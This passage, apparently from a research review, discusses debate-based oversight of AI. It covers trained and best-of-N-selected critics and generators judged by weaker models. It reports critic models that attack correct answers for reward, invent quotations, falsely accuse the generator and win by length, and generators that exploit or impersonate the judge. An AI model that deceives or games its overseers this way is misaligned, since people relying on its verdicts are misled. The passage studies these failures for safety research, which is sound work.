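Here the judge accepts a share $a$ of the correct answers and a share $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of all answers that are correct is $p$, and the share that the judge accepts is $q$. The coefficient is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. The judge in the earlier example was right only 42% of the time, but her coefficient is 0.18, so her verdicts still carry some information. In training, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

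Slower learning may explain part of this stability. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator, so the generator had less chance to learn to exploit the judge. The comparison also rests on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical method overstates how certain the difference in accuracy is.

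The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when its prompt told it to confirm them, because its reward favoured attacking. Some of its objections pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, while others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early runs with no word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50, 100 or 150 words. They think critics will exploit the judge unless developers add such restrictions.

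The critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem when the judge could not reason before voting and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. Letting the generator reply to the critic made this judge's verdicts more reliable and almost restored the accuracy reached with the stronger judge. Replies had not helped with the stronger judge.

In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic and rewarded it using the true answers. It became reasonably good at deciding whether a solution was correct. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. A critic's knowledge may therefore fail to reach the judge even when the critic is rewarded for honesty.

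### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training runs are expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a substitute in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). Instead of updating a model's weights, the program generates many outputs and selects those that do best in the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the generator and the critic, and the main judge was a weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B. The procedure works as follows:

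1. The generator writes 50 solutions to a question, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
2. The judge reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the program calculates the average score it would get if the critic drew $m$ critiques and used the one that lowered the score most.
4. Using these averages, it calculates how often each solution would come first if the generator drew $n$ solutions and kept the one with the highest score.
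5. The generator's accuracy is the probability that the solution it keeps is correct.

If $N$ solutions have ranks from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, the generator keeps the one with rank $k$ with probability

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, increasing $n$ from 1 to 10 raises the chance of keeping the top one from 2% to 18%. The program can change $n$ and $m$ separately, which shows what optimizing each player contributes. Setting $m = 1$ gives an ordinary prompted critic.

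Optimizing the critic matters only if it changes which solution the judge scores higher. In this invented example, the judge scores a wrong solution and a correct one after reading each of three critiques.

| Solution | Judge's scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Correct | 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The wrong solution ranks first with a prompted critic, but the correct one ranks first if the critic always finds its most damaging objection. A harsher critic would not have helped if the average critique had already put the correct solution first.

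Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench for programming, ARC-AGI-1 for visual puzzles, and miniF2F for proofs in the formal language Lean. On the programming questions and the proofs, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this problem. On the puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

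Letting the generator reply to the critic helped with programming and puzzles but made the proofs worse. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the researchers let the generator think at greater length instead. Debate did better than longer thinking on programming and puzzles, but worse on proofs.

Optimizing the critic did not significantly change overall accuracy. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, because the stronger critiques included a numerical counterexample. It made the generator less accurate on another question, because even the strongest critique contained no working counterexample.

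One of the successful critiques shows how a judge can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. For a random walk starting in the middle of a three-point path, a proposed formula put the average number of steps needed to visit both ends at 6. The critique put it at 4, and the judge's probability that the solution was correct fell to 0. The true average is 5, because the first step always reaches one end and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The judge was right to reject the formula, but anyone who relied on the critique would have learned a false answer.

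Arcadia Alignment calls its result on optimizing the critic inconclusive. Generating the outputs cost about $500 per question, which kept the sample small, and the measurements became noisier as selection concentrated on the few strongest critiques. The generator might also need much more optimization before a prompted critic is no longer enough. A second set of 30 randomly chosen questions gave similar results, so the choice of difficult questions probably doesn't explain the finding. The critic also had to write without first reasoning in private, so it sometimes raised several false objections before a real one, which could make the judge distrust it.

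A follow-up analysis in the comments separated two effects of generating more critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot because it gave a steadier estimate of each solution. Selecting the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions when the generator could reply. A developer may therefore get much of the benefit by asking one prompted critic for several critiques.

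### A second voice and a trained opponent

Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about training the critic, and consider it essential to train both players together. In their preliminary runs, a frozen critic did no better than no critic. They give no figures for these runs, so this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the experiment by Ye and colleagues, in which a student model learned to get long, unhelpful answers past a fixed critic.

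The amount of optimization may explain the disagreement. Selecting from 50 solutions can find only the kinds of solution the model already writes, and it treats each question separately. If a trick succeeds on one question, training can teach the model to use it on all of them, as when the generator learned to impersonate the judge. A prompted critic may be enough until the generator finds such a trick. Testing this would require long training runs with prompted, frozen and trained critics at the same learning rate.

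The case for a second voice is stronger because it does not depend on this question. A second voice helped judges in the experiments with hidden text, and it reduced exploitation of the judge in both 2026 studies of mathematics, programming and proofs. The main condition is that the second voice knows something the judge doesn't, either because it has read a hidden text or because it is better at the task.

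A trained critic can improve the generator without helping the judge understand the question better. Kenton and colleagues cite concurrent work on easier mathematics problems in which the generator became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Arnesen and colleagues found that training the debaters made the judge more accurate, which is more encouraging for an overseer who wants to learn from the debate itself. However, their debaters argued about a text, and the judge was a language model.

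None of these training experiments used a person's verdicts as the reward. Carro and colleagues found that people and language models can respond differently to the same kind of debate, so training that succeeds with a model as judge may not succeed with a person. Before relying on trained debaters to inform people, a developer would need to repeat all four comparisons with people as judges.
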